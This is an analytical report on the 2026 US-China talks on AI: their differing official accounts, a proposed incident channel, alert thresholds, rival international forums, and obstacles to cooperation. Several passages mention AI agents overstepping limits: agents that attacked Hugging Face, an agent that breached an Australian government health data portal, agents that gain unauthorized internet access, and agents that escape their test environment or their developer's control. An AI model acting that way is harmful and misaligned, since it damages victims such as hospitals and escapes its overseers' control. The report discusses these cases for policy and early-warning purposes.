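The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose abilities alarmed officials in both capitals. A senior official said before Trump's visit to Beijing in May that the White House wanted a communication channel on AI like those it had in other areas, according to the same report.

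Washington had talked about an emergency line, but China's account of the summit was broader. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development as well as its governance.

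The accounts of Xi's state visit to Washington that September differ in the same way. The White House version below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and from InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
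| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Meant to help de-escalate serious incidents | For "AI-related incidents", with no mention of how serious |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The governments' descriptions also differ on whether the dialogue had already begun. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the US administration said the "inaugural" talks would take place in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Reuters had expected the September talks to be devoted exclusively to AI (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), but the ministry's description makes them sound more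 like one item in a trade negotiation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the dialogue. They meet regularly and have the authority to make a deal, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. However, neither runs an agency that tests AI models, and a dispute over tariffs could easily delay a meeting about runaway AI agents.

### Did the November exchange take place?

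On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The only AI agreement known to have come out of that meeting concerned the military. Bessent described it on television on 20 November, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions he gave of the agreement. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's gun that fires automatically at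 an incoming missile would break the first rule but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The dialogue had not yet taken place. Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was published on 24 November with a note that the next round was due that month. In Taiwan, United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for the meeting within the trade mechanism.

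No public report is known to confirm that the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The public statements that followed were hostile. United Daily News reported that on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus, partly through new limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. Days later Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", as quoted in Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

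### What an incident channel needs

Two governments can easily install a telephone line between their capitals, but deciding who answers it, when to call and what to say is harder.

| Requirement | What the governments have to settle | What exists publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | An office in each country that answers at any hour, with staff who understand AI models | None announced |
| Definition of an incident | A threshold that both sides apply in the same way | Only general phrases such as "serious incidents" |
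| Rules on sharing | What a warning must contain, what it may leave out and how the recipient may use it | None published |
| Reports from developers | A duty to tell their own government quickly | Partial in both countries |
| Steps after an alert | Who acts, who replies and when the leaders get involved | None published |

InfoCom reported in September that the channel had no start date. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private, but a developer or a hospital would not know.

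American experts have suggested different thresholds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

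The two thresholds would produce different results in the Hugging Face case. Triolo's would have required the United States to tell China about the attack even though the victim was American, while Chan's might not have required any report. Triolo's is better for early warning, because an agent that has broken into one company may soon try others, but it would produce many more alerts. A sensible compromise would require a brief notice for any break-in by an agent that its developer cannot control, and a call between senior officials once the harm becomes serious. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

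To act on a warning, the Shanghai hospital would need to know which addresses the agent was using, what it was looking for and how to block it, but not the model's weights. The hospital would probably also want to know which software flaw the agent had exploited, and American officials might fear that Chinese intelligence would use that flaw elsewhere. The developer would also have reason to say little, because China's amended Cybersecurity Law could make it liable for the damage. A rule that neither government may use a warning as evidence for penalties would make developers more willing to be frank, though it would be hard to persuade the victims to accept it.

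The two governments can pass on only the warnings they receive. Triolo says both countries first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under present rules, neither government could count on receiving a report about an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

Open-weight models create another difficulty. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models", as EconoTimes puts it. But if a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model, the developer in Hangzhou cannot see what it is doing, so Beijing would have no warning to send.

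Even a well-designed channel can fail in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China refused. An AI channel staffed by engineers might do better, because they could exchange technical facts without appearing to make a political concession.

### The forums each country favors

China wants the United Nations at the center of global AI governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and warned against technological barriers and confrontation between blocs, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. The UN includes nearly every country, so its decisions have a legitimacy that China and the United States cannot provide on their own. It also gives Beijing a large audience of developing countries that worry more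 about getting access to AI than about losing control of it.

China is building its own forum for many of the same countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 nations, mainly from the developing world, formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference that month, which would make 29 with China included. Xi also offered training programs to developing countries (Quartz, 2026). A government with few AI engineers gains more from free training and open models than from a seminar on superhuman AI. But the organization has not yet shown that it can test a model or respond to an incident.

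The United States has preferred to work with a smaller group. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network took "safety" out of its name in late 2025, as the American and British institutes had already done.

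Small groups of partners can move quickly. The British and American testers published their warning about Kimi K3 within a week of its release, while a UN body would have had trouble agreeing on who should do the work. But China, whose developers' models most often rival American ones, was not among the network's founding members. CnAISDA would be an awkward counterpart because it does no testing of its own.

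Trump's views limit what any larger forum can do. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports his remark that he and Xi both want regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules. That position leaves room for an alert channel with Beijing but very little for a UN regulator.

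Countries outside the bilateral channel have reason to care about the result. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A channel between the United States and China would not have warned the Australian government about the breach.

### What talks could achieve

China and the United States have reason to talk even if they do not trust each other. If an American AI agent accidentally attacks a Chinese power station, China may think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation would benefit both countries. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, though they remained enemies.

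Talks would also help each government learn about the other. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn the same about the United States, which is a disadvantage if one sees AI as a race. But accurate information can make both countries safer, because a government that overestimates its rival's progress may rush its own models.

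The change in American policy in 2026 is encouraging. An administration with little interest in talks began to prepare for them within weeks of seeing what one model could do. Unofficial contacts helped keep discussion going in the meantime. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) welcomes the official dialogue.

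Abiri suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This could be productive because each country could enforce a shared minimum under its own law. The two could agree, for example, that developers must test whether an agent can break out of its test environment, and neither would have to show the other its tests. TC260's interest in mutual recognition of test results is consistent with this approach.

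Beijing and Washington would first need a common definition of a frontier model. Triolo expected the September talks to start with that definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A model could easily be large enough to fall under China's proposed export controls and still score below the American threshold for hacking ability.

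### What could empty them

Each side suspects the other's motives. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears it is losing the AI race. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he means it, he has little reason to help Chinese laboratories, even with safety.

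His department's recent work makes the problem worse. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the official who leads the US side of the dialogue also helped produce a rule that China later complained about. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

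The agencies are a second obstacle. Asia Society argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action. It also cites the turnover of senior American officials every four years. Washington's testing center has no leader and China has no single testing center, so even if Bessent and He agreed on a threshold, they would have nobody to apply it.

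Tsinghua CISS criticizes Beijing for not yet setting out a clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it comes from a center at a leading Chinese university. The center warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue, but it thinks the Hugging Face attack made regular communication more important.

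According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be about as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he thinks talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

These obstacles matter less for an incident channel than for anything more ambitious. Joint testing rules would touch the abilities the two countries compete over and would require capable agencies on both sides. Sending a warning would take a few technical staff, a short list of triggers and some protection for what each side reveals. To test their channel, the governments could hold a drill in which one sends an invented alert about an escaped agent and the other tries to reach the right hospital in time.
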